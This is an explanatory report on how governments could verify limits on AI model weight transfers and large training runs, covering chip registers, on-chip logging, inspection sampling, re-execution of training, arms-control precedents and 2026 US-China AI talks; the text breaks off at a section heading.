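# Verifying Controls on AI Model Weights and on Training Compute

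## Model weights, training compute and verification

Governments that want to limit the spread of advanced artificial intelligence can restrict finished models, which are stored as computer files, or the computing power that developers need to make them. Both kinds of rule raise the problem of verification, which is how one party can check that another is complying, using evidence the other cannot easily fake. Research on verification for AI is new. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found only a handful of papers on it from 2023 to 2025, and they warn that many of the proposed methods still need to be built or stress-tested. Much of the theory therefore comes from the study of arms control, where states have debated inspections for a century.

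### Weights and compute

The model behind a modern chatbot is in effect a very long formula. Its behavior depends on its weights (also called parameters), which are numbers set through training rather than by a programmer. During training, computers repeatedly run text through the formula, measure how badly it predicted what came next, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The final weights are saved in a file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study from the American research institute RAND, describes weights as the parameters that encode an AI's core intelligence. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, without the training data or the people who built it.

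Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, while the know-how behind them is in source code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation. Unlike know-how, a weight file is a definite object, so an inspector can ask where it is.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model's weights, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For models that use all their weights at every step, a common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Training a model with 2 trillion weights on about 8 trillion tokens thus takes roughly 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that rules on large training runs often use.

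A transfer control applies once a model exists, and forbids the event of a copy of the weights, or use of the model, reaching someone who should not have it. Compute controls limit the long process of training, before there is a model to steal. Export rules for chips are compute controls because they restrict hardware rather than the model. These controls can partly replace a treaty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, remark that if chip export controls and very strong security around weights preserved the American lead, the US government could govern frontier development through domestic law, at least for a time.

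### How a model's abilities cross a border

There are at least six routes. Which of them counts as an export is a separate, legal question.

- Licensed transfer: the holder sends the weights abroad with a government's permission.
- Open-weight release: the holder publishes the file for anyone to download.
- Secret transfer by the holder: the company or state that owns the weights passes them on and conceals it.
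- Theft, or exfiltration: an intruder or an insider takes a copy against the holder's will. Irregular's summary of *Securing AI Model Weights*, which its chief executive co-wrote, puts the number of distinct lines of attack at 38.
- Hosted access: the weights stay with the provider, and a customer abroad sends questions over a network and receives the answers.
- Distillation: someone collects a model's answers and trains another model on them, so that the new model acquires some of the old one's abilities.

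*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, classes the open release of a model among events so plain that they need no verification regime. The paper also rates agreements to transfer AI resources, including finished models and network access, as verifiable today within political limits. If nothing arrives, the recipient will complain. Agreements not to transfer these resources lack that check, because both sides of a secret transfer want silence and the victim of a theft may not know it has happened. With hosted access and distillation, a model's abilities can go abroad while every weight file stays where it should, so inspecting the files would not reveal the transfer.

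Verification of training compute has a similar gap. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that developers can get around checks that trace chip shipments by renting data-center capacity in another jurisdiction.

### A training run and a file compared

If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. That rate is about 40 percent of the peak for Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,000 chips running continuously. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so the chips alone draw about 22 megawatts. Assuming servers, networking and cooling draw as much again, the site draws about 45 megawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt and would reduce both the chip count and the power draw, but the site would still be an industrial installation.

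Suppose the resulting model has 2 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second, with no other traffic and no losses, moves the file in 1,600 seconds. Some developers store two bytes per parameter, which doubles both the file size and the transfer time.

| | Training run | Transfer of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 10^26 FLOP | 2 terabytes |
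| Equipment | about 32,000 chips | one network link, or one portable drive |
| Power | about 45 megawatts | negligible |
| Time | 90 days | about 27 minutes |

A slower link changes little. At one gigabit a second the transfer takes about four and a half hours.

Running the model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Twenty-five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can just hold the weights, and a working system needs somewhat more. Most verification research addresses a much larger scale. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips over several months, and they judge four of their six layers of verification unlikely to work against a small deployment of a frontier model. Most compute monitoring therefore misses someone who obtains the weights, unless they intend to serve the model to millions of users.

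Copying a file of model weights also leaves the original in place, so counting the files at the declared site does not reveal the theft. Stolen uranium, by contrast, leaves a shortage that an audit can find.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the features that make compute suitable for verification: frontier developers need it, large clusters are detectable, outsiders can measure it, governments can deny access to it, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Weights are initially just as concentrated, held by a few developers, but a single leak can permanently end that concentration, whereas smuggling a shipment of chips gives the recipient only those chips.

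### Judging a verification system

The probability of detection is the chance that a real violation raises an alarm, and it depends on which path the cheater takes. Baker and colleagues reason that a party determined to cheat will choose the least guarded path, so a system is about as strong as its weakest part, although a party that spreads small violations over several parts may be even harder to detect.

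Training a model takes much longer than copying its weights, so inspectors have more time to detect it. Suppose they have a 2 percent chance of noticing either activity on any given day, independently of the other days. They would catch a 90-day training run with probability 1 − 0.98^90, or about 84 percent, but would catch a 27-minute transfer of weights only about 0.04 percent of the time. Nobody knows the true rates, which surely differ between the two activities, and logs or witnesses may reveal a transfer later.

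Verification must also detect a violation early enough for others to act on it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, observes that a system which catches a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. A large training run can produce evidence for weeks before it yields a usable model. A transfer of weights, however, is complete by about the time anyone could notice it, and no inspector can then confirm that the recipient has deleted every copy.

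Even a low rate of false alarms can lead to frequent accusations against parties that kept the rule. If inspectors check two hundred data centers every month and err once in a hundred checks, they accuse an innocent operator about twice a month. In an agreement between rivals, each of these accusations can cause a small diplomatic crisis.

The remaining test is what verification reveals about the inspected party beyond the fact being checked. This test conflicts with the others, because giving inspectors more access improves detection but also exposes more unrelated information.

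Technical analysis alone cannot settle how much verification of model weights and training compute is enough. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to tolerate. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

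### Declarations and concealment

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large-scale computing into two tasks. The first is to confirm that declared uses are what their owners claim, and the second is to confirm that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers.

Checking a declaration is much easier than finding undeclared sites. A declaration gives inspectors a place to go and a claim to test. They can take samples, and a mismatch calls for an explanation. A search for undeclared sites has no such starting point, and when it finds nothing, how much inspectors learn depends on how good the search was. For example, suppose they initially put the chance of cheating at 20 percent. If their search would find a hidden site half the time, finding nothing lowers their estimate only to 11 percent. If it would find one 90 percent of the time, the estimate falls to about 2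 percent.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had successfully hidden programs before, so the lack of direct evidence surprised nobody. But Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996.

Verifying a negative claim about training compute is at least a bounded task, because chips can be counted. A verifier who knows roughly how many chips a country owns can ask what they have been used for (compute accounting). There is no comparable total for copies of model weights, and finding a file in its declared place does not show how many other copies exist. Scher and Thiergart make a related point about monitoring how a deployed model is used, which requires knowing about every running copy. They consider it more promising to stop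 the weights from leaving a data center and then monitor that data center closely. The verifier can then check a declared site instead of searching for copies everywhere, provided that no copy got out beforehand.

### Why reassurance can be too expensive

Coe and Vaynman ask why arms control agreements are rare, given that they would save both sides the cost of an arms race or a war. A state can also show that it is not arming by letting others inspect it.

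In their model one state may arm in secret while another watches. Each attempt to arm costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it fails, the watcher detects it with probability $\tau$. The saving from an agreement, $S$, is the most that the watcher can offer as a reward for restraint. Secret cheating does not pay as long as

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,(W - V)$$

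Here $\delta$ discounts future payoffs, $W$ is the arming state's expected payoff from a conflict once it has the new weapons, and $V$ is its payoff if the agreement collapses. The left side is the reward the cheater risks losing, and the right side is the expected gain from trying to cheat.

Better monitoring raises $\tau$ and makes the deal easier to keep. Coe and Vaynman show that if openness had no other effect, the two states could always open up enough to reach a deal. But inspectors also learn about bases, weak points and people, which helps their state in any later conflict. Past a certain degree of openness, that state gains more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal. Monitoring must therefore be transparent enough for the inspecting state and safe enough for the inspected one, and sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

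Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow the regime, even though there were no longer any weapons to find. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad arms limits would have required because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered large warships, which spies could count. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine make up almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries, so the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting security probably matters widely. This doesn't show how often it was the deciding obstacle.

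An example from nuclear arms control applies to AI almost unchanged. A ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, is easier to verify than a ban on turning existing material into weapons. Production takes place in a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. Turning the material into weapons is a small, quick activity that could take place at many military bases, so verification must be far more intrusive to provide the same confidence. Training a model resembles producing the material, while copying its weights resembles turning the material into weapons, except that copying is even smaller in scale and quicker.

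The inequality supports the same conclusion. The detection probability $\tau$ is weighted by $1-\lambda$, the chance that cheating does not succeed at once. A secret training run is unlikely to be finished in any given week, so $\lambda$ is small and monitoring does much to deter cheating. But a file transfer nearly always succeeds immediately, so $\lambda$ is close to 1, the term containing $\tau$ nearly vanishes, and only the penalty after the fact deters. The model assumes that successful arming becomes known immediately, which is far too optimistic for a quietly copied file.

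### Telling uses apart

The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the variation with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, judging by the technology's physical features, how it is developed and deployed, and how quickly it can be converted from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and what they see reveals more when integration is high.

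| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspection or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, space systems since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the dead zone. Among the 24 technologies they studied, the only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems. A technology's position can also change. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, in large part because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Once the missiles were in silos, American negotiators stopped demanding inspections.

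Vaynman and Volpe themselves stress that technology is only one influence on such outcomes. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leadership, can lead adversaries to accept intensive verification.

Vaynman and Volpe expect insurmountable obstacles to international controls on military uses of AI. Their forecast applies more to a rule against military AI than to a limit on training. Their data set excludes components such as microprocessors, so it does not test a rule about chips. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP applies to any training run above that size, so it does not require anyone to distinguish military models from civilian ones.

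Training clusters nonetheless pose both problems. A hall with 32,000 chips is easy to notice, but it is hard to tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and the operator can switch between the two without rebuilding anything. Daley adds that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector who studies its network traffic and workload to check a threshold could also learn how fast the state can mobilize computing power and how a leading laboratory organizes its work. Much therefore depends on whether engineers can build instruments that check the threshold and reveal little else. Daley calls this property filterability, and regards it as conjecture that monitoring could achieve it against a determined state. Training clusters would belong near nuclear plants in the table if monitoring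 can achieve it, and closer to the dead zone if it cannot.

Controls on model weights are hard to verify. An encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted data, a hospital and an army can use the same weights without modification, and making another copy costs almost nothing. A search for hidden copies would need access to storage and networks across the whole economy, including the most secret parts of government. Even at a declared site, there is an extreme trade-off between verification and security, because an inspector who receives the weights to examine them has obtained what the rule was meant to withhold.

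## Checking a limit on large training runs at declared data centers

An agreement could require the United States and China to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP in advance and let inspectors monitor it. Either side could still train as large a model as it liked, provided it warned the other. Daley's essay uses nearly the same rule as its test case. Daley thinks the bargain is plausible if both governments expect the competition to continue, doubt that a small lead would last, and care more about avoiding the cost of an emergency effort to catch up than about secrecy. A government that expects a lead in AI to be decisive and permanent has little reason to sign, even with better inspection.

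In Daley's version, national law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. The two countries would jointly run a technical secretariat, which would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if it found signs of a violation. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences.

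*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the early technical design for such a check. Governments would keep a register of chips. Each chip would occasionally save a trace of what it was doing, the operator would have to explain every trace, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for tampering. Shavit assumed an opponent that had a state's hackers and would break the rule only if it could still appear to comply. He presented the design as a set of open problems that, if solved, would be enough for a working system. Later authors have worked on those problems or looked for ways around them.

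### A register of chips

The check begins with a list of every advanced AI chip, its owner and its location, because inspectors can only draw samples from chips they know about. Smuggled chips and secret sites need other methods. Manufacturers often burn a serial number into each chip, and very few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could record each one as it leaves the factory and track its later sales. But by 2023 customers had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many lack the security features that Shavit's design requires, and governments may be unable to find some of them. Training runs small enough to fit on those chips would escape the system.

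Scher and Thiergart compare two ways of tracking chips. In the first, which could start immediately, inspectors visit the declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. In the second, each chip proves its location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. However, the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can send the replies from somewhere else. A government may prefer remote reporting because it can keep foreign inspectors out of the building and disclose only a chip's rough position, but Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would first need better protection against tampering.

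Inspectors can also use a register to leave out sites that are too small to matter. The size cutoff depends on how well developers can spread one run over several sites. At the earlier rate of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, seven sites with 5,000 chips each could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if no efficiency were lost in linking them. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

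### Activity logs and saved weights

A chip that takes part in training a large model holds a slice of the model's weights in its memory and updates it at every step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would pause the chip at random moments and copy this slice to storage that the operator keeps. The firmware would also compute a hash of the slice, a short string derived from the data. The same data always produces the same hash, and in practice nobody can find other data that produces it. Inspectors would receive the hash and could later ask the operator for the data that produced it. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew when the copy would happen could swap in harmless weights just before it.

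Saving snapshots slows training. Shavit's examples assume that each chip saves one every ten days on average, so a cluster of 32,000 chips would save 3,200 a day, or one every 27 seconds. The chips in a training run have to wait for each other, so if each snapshot paused the whole cluster for one second, the run would lose nearly 4 percent of its time.

An operator could also install firmware that keeps no logs. To prevent this, the chip must run only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and the manufacturer must sign only versions that keep logs. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. The mechanism is harder to rely on between rival states, because China would have to trust firmware from American companies and the United States would have to trust firmware from Chinese ones. Shavit acknowledges that a manufacturer working with the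 operator could build in a hidden way to switch the logging off.

The same chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell these jobs from training. Until someone finds one, some chips must stay exempt, and the system can verify compliance only for the chips that an operator submits.

Inspectors can assess the size of a data center on site, but they will probably need chips with activity logs to detect an unauthorized training run, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The paper surveys ten verification methods and ways to evade them.

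### How many chips inspectors must examine

A data center's operator has unlimited physical access to its chips, which is enough to defeat their protections. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from a later examination. Inspectors would therefore pick chips at random from the register, confirm their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They could do this on site, or the operator could remove the storage drives and ship the servers to a neutral location.

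If a share $f$ of the chips took part in a violation and inspectors examine $n$ chips, the chance that they find at least one of these is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

For $f$ = 1 percent, 229 samples give a 90 percent chance of detection. A run on 32,000 chips would be 1 percent of the total in a country that has registered 3.2 million. In a country with ten times as many chips, 229 samples would give the same chance of detecting a run ten times as large, because for a given number of samples the chance depends only on the share of chips used.

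The formula assumes that every chip used in the training run shows evidence of it when inspected. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, about 5 percent will save none in a given month, which raises the required number of inspections from 229 to 242. If the operator can wipe the evidence from half the chips without leaving a trace, inspectors need about 460. If it can wipe all of them, no number of inspections is enough, so the security of the chips matters far more than the size of the sample.

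Shavit's version of the formula also accounts for how long the run lasts and how soon inspectors want to find it. The table gives some of his estimates for a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. The estimates assume H100 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second.

| Training compute | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
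|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

A low threshold would give inspectors too many small runs to check, which is a practical reason to set it high. A cheater gains very little by training more slowly. The run needs fewer chips at a time, but inspectors get more rounds of sampling, and Shavit finds that the chance of escaping detection rises by less than 5 percent. Splitting a run among several companies does help if inspectors audit each company separately. He suggests treating all the world's chips as a single pool, which takes many more inspections and is probably feasible only for the largest runs.

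To estimate how many inspectors this would take, he assumes a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere would take some 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

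These estimates allow discovery up to a month after the run has ended, when the operator may already have copied the weights. They also cover only runs that reach twice the threshold, because a snapshot from before the threshold doesn't prove a violation. Inspectors can address both problems by setting a lower trigger and sampling continuously. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, they could start asking about undeclared weights at 2 × 10^25, which a steady 90-day run totaling 10^26 reaches on day 18. This requires more inspections and more questioning of operators whose runs would have stopped well short of the limit.

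### Repeating parts of the declared run

A hash proves that certain weights were on a certain chip. To learn where the weights came from, inspectors need what Shavit calls a training transcript: the settings of the run, its training data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves during the run. The inspectors load one checkpoint on trusted machines, repeat the recorded steps, and check whether the results match the next checkpoint and the slice of weights that the chip logged. If the transcript passes, inspectors also learn the total compute, the kind of data, and the share of each training method.

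Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the run itself. Repeating 1 percent of a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10^24 operations, which would occupy 1,000 chips for about 29 days. Inspectors could detect a large violation by repeating even less. A site with 50,000 chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so an operator who hides a run of 10^26 FLOP there must invent records for about 64 percent of the site's working time. Five segments drawn at random would have a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one invented record.

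Making sure that an invented record fails the test is harder. Repeating the same training steps on the same data can give slightly different numbers, so inspectors must tolerate small discrepancies, which gives a forger some leeway. Shavit thought it plausible that nobody could construct a second, false transcript leading to the same weights, but he did not prove it. Baker and colleagues' list of open problems still includes how to detect code and data designed to pass partial re-execution.

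The trusted machines hold a rival's checkpoints, data and methods during the test, so both governments must be confident that the cluster leaks nothing. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

### Accounting for the remaining compute

Suppose inspectors have confirmed everything the operator declared. They still need to know whether the chips had time to do anything else. A site with 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, can perform this many operations in 90 days:

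$$50{,}000 \times 4\times10^{14} \times 7.776\times10^{6} \approx 1.6\times10^{26}$$

If confirmed work accounts for 95 percent of this, the remaining 5 percent is about 8 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a twelfth of the threshold, so this site alone cannot have completed a forbidden run in those 90 days.

The same 5 percent becomes a problem when it recurs across quarters or sites, because a developer can pause training, save a checkpoint and resume months later or at another site. Thirteen sites of this size, each with 5 percent unexplained, leave enough compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a single quarter, and one such site leaves enough in thirteen quarters, a little over three years. Inspectors who check each site and each quarter separately would approve every account and miss the run. They have to add up the unexplained compute from all quarters and from all sites under one government's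 control. In a country with 3.2 million chips, the unexplained share must stay below 1 percent even in a single quarter, since 1 percent of the country's compute for that quarter is already 10^26 FLOP.

Adding up the sites' totals has a second benefit, because measurement errors partly cancel and hidden work does not. Suppose inspectors can measure each site's work with a typical error of 2 percent, or about 3 × 10^24 operations. A cheater who spreads 10^26 undeclared operations evenly over sixteen sites exceeds the declared total at each by about twice the typical error, which is suspicious but could be chance. For all sixteen sites together, the typical error is only about 1.2 × 10^25 operations if the errors are independent, and the excess is about eight times that, which is too large to be chance. The errors would not be independent if, for example, inspectors made a wrong assumption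 about how fast the chips run, which would distort every site's measurement in the same direction.

Operators can also hide computation by declaring permitted work truthfully but exaggerating how long it took. If a job ran for 72 days at 50 percent of the chips' peak speed, an operator who claims it ran at 40 percent can report that it took 90 days. The extra 18 days would be enough for about 4 × 10^25 operations. Re-execution would not expose the lie, because the declared job is real. Inspectors need an independent estimate of how efficiently the job can run on that cluster and how much power it should draw. Baker and colleagues consider this modeling an unsolved problem.

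Wasil and colleagues expect that inspectors could estimate a data center's number of operations from its metered energy use, but only precisely enough to notice large violations. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably classify work from power consumption alone if a state were trying to fool them. They think this would be more likely to work if the operator temporarily gave inspectors access to its code, so that they could first record what known jobs look like.

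### Inspectors and cables in place of new chips

Shavit's design depends on chips that protect their own logs. Scher and Thiergart argue that states without such chips can often use physical access instead. Guards, cameras and regular visits can establish that chips stay in place while engineers develop chips that can prove it remotely. Some governments will find physical access harder to accept, but it allows verification to start much sooner.

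Their most practical suggestion is for inspectors to allow fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the links between groups to a low speed. Training on many chips requires the groups to exchange gradients, the corrections each group has worked out for the weights, while answering questions requires little traffic beyond the text itself. For the model with 2 trillion weights, one full set of gradients is as large as the weight file and takes the same four and a half hours to send over a link of one gigabit a second. A training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. If a group of 128 chips answered questions instead, producing 100,000 fragments of text a second at four bytes each, it would need only about 3 megabits a second, less than a three-hundredth of the link's capacity.

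Inspectors can check a bandwidth limit by examining the wiring, without access to anyone's code. Scher and Thiergart think minor modifications of existing technology would suffice. Distributed training is again the weak point, because developers are learning to exchange gradients less often and in compressed form. With each improvement, the limit would have to be lower, and a limit set too low would interfere with permitted services, particularly those that transmit images or video.

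### Six layers of verification

Shavit relied mostly on the chip for verification, whereas Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. Two of the layers use separate devices that engineers could fit to existing chips. Baker and colleagues also extend the approach from training to large-scale use of finished models. Their study, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, draws on the existing literature and on interviews with 18 experts, whom they asked to point out errors and omissions.

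| Layer | What it inspects | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Traces of activity that the chip itself logs | The fullest view of the code, data and models on the chip | Some versions are common for cybersecurity; verification needs unsolved technical work and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Differences between actual and declared work | Proposed; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
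| Analog sensors, with re-execution | Power draw and similar measurements; samples of declared work | Whether declared work is reproducible and adds up to the expected total | Proposed; needs sensors, trusted clusters and better analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees know | Potentially any violation, including hidden sites | Could start soon; depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are |
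| Interviews | What employees say under questioning | Inconsistencies between accounts | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications, computer systems | Potentially any violation, though outsiders find it hard to check | In use for other purposes; effectiveness against AI violations unclear |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but conclude that cheaters could probably circumvent all three technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. For now, a government verifying a limit would have to rely on people. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little preparation, and a training run on tens of thousands of chips involves many employees. But nobody can calculate the chance that one of them will talk, and it may be small in a closed military program.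 Wasil and colleagues note that a determined state can keep the number of insiders small or cut off their contact with inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial remedy.

The six layers also provide less redundancy than six independent layers would. If three independent layers each have a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, a cheater escapes all of them only one time in eight. But a government that controls the chipmaker, the data center and the employees' passports can attack several layers together.

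Some of the components already exist. Nvidia sells chips with a feature called Confidential Computing, which runs a program in a sealed environment that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. Rivals could use it to run a test they had both approved without showing each other the data. Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They also describe a proposed device called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), a secure processor attached to an AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. Both would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

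Researchers have also begun experiments on confidentiality. Daley cites recent work that measured and then reduced the unnecessary information leaked in six narrowly defined verification tasks. The work did not cover a whole inspection system.

### The threshold as a measure of capability

Even a perfectly verified limit may stop serving its purpose. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a run below 10^26 FLOP may eventually produce the kind of model the limit was meant to flag. Developers can also improve a model after its main training. Daley points to reasoning models, which gain new abilities by computing for longer before they answer, without a new training run to declare.

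If efficiency doubled every year, after three years 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP would achieve what took 10^26 FLOP at the start. Governments could lower the threshold to match, but verification would be much harder. The share of chips used in a violation would fall from 1 percent to 0.125 percent, and the number of samples needed for a 90 percent chance of detection would rise from 229 to about 1,840. If 5 percent of each site's compute were unexplained, two sites rather than thirteen would have enough for a forbidden run within a quarter. Faster chips add to the problem, since fewer of them can do the same work.

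Careful wording of the rule can answer part of the objection. The rule can count all the compute that went into a set of weights, including training after the main phase, since a transcript that starts from an earlier model shows where that model came from. Counting this way also prevents a developer from evading the limit by splitting one run into several smaller ones. Shavit's design would even support rules about training methods. In his example, once a model has received more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on writing code, developers could not train it beyond a given score on chosen tests. Computation at the time of use changes no weights, so covering it would require monitoring deployed models.

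Daley answers that the threshold provides a warning and does not measure capability. He defends it for the near term because a large run is a visible industrial event, and he expects that governments will have to change what they monitor as the technology changes. Baker and colleagues set their threshold in chips and months instead of a fixed number of operations, so it rises as chips improve. A rising threshold keeps inspection affordable, but it leaves out models that would have counted as dangerous a few years before. That seems acceptable for an agreement meant to give notice of the next major advance, but a rising threshold would be a poor basis for preventing the spread of an ability already known to be dangerous.

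### Better monitoring and better spying

Daley accepts that sensors and automated analysis can let states verify more while intruding less, but points out that the same tools extract more from whatever the inspected state discloses. A series of simple confirmations that no violation occurred may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures show how reliable a country's computing base is. Even sparse data can indicate when a new model is due if it is combined with satellite images, hiring and publications. Because a rival can store the data, the inspected state also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from it.

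Daley describes the loop that results. A state that fears such inferences restricts the data it provides, which leaves the other side with more doubt. The other side's domestic critics cite that doubt to demand closer inspection, which revives the first state's fear. A better monitoring system can therefore make an agreement less likely.

Hashes, neutral inspection sites and bandwidth limits all restrict what inspectors learn. Daley proposes that a technical body also state exactly what each instrument can reveal beyond compliance, test how much information leaks when inspectors repeat their queries or combine sources, limit how long anyone keeps the data, and give the inspected state evidence of how inspectors handled it. He concedes that some leakage is unavoidable and that these safeguards do not bind the other side's intelligence agencies.

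He also wants governments to jointly test evasion methods before they negotiate. Opponents of a nuclear test ban emphasized during the talks that a state might muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, which each side chose to suit its case. Agreed tests with independent replication would make it harder to claim that every imaginable trick proves a limit unverifiable. He cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An AI agreement could not wait that long, so he proposes short cycles of testing that might begin unofficially.

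The risk of espionage is serious enough to rule out some methods between rivals, especially free access to transcripts. It is a weaker objection to chip registers, wiring inspections and hashes, which disclose much less. But with those methods alone, inspectors could establish only that the site's layout makes a large run difficult, and would have to trust the operator's account of much of what the chips compute.

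### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. According to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026), a Greek account, the White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would qualify or what information the governments would share.

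The publicly stated aims of the US-China AI dialogue have not included verifying training runs. Before Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent traveled to China in November, he named these aims, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and warning each other of incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him similarly. Sharing testing practices does not oblige either government to prove anything about its own models.

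Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. The promise concerns the use of AI in war and does not cover training compute.

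Specialists had expected little more. They predicted a system for reporting incidents but no comprehensive agreement on AI in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, published between the two summits. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in the article that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, then a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel. A rule on training runs would need similar institutions and the power to inspect.

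## Finding hidden training and smuggled chips

A government could follow the rules at every declared data center while training a forbidden model elsewhere on unregistered chips. Inspectors can search for the hidden data center, or trace chips from the factory to find out where each one went. Researchers without access to secret intelligence have tried both methods, so there is public evidence of how well they work.

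### Looking for the building

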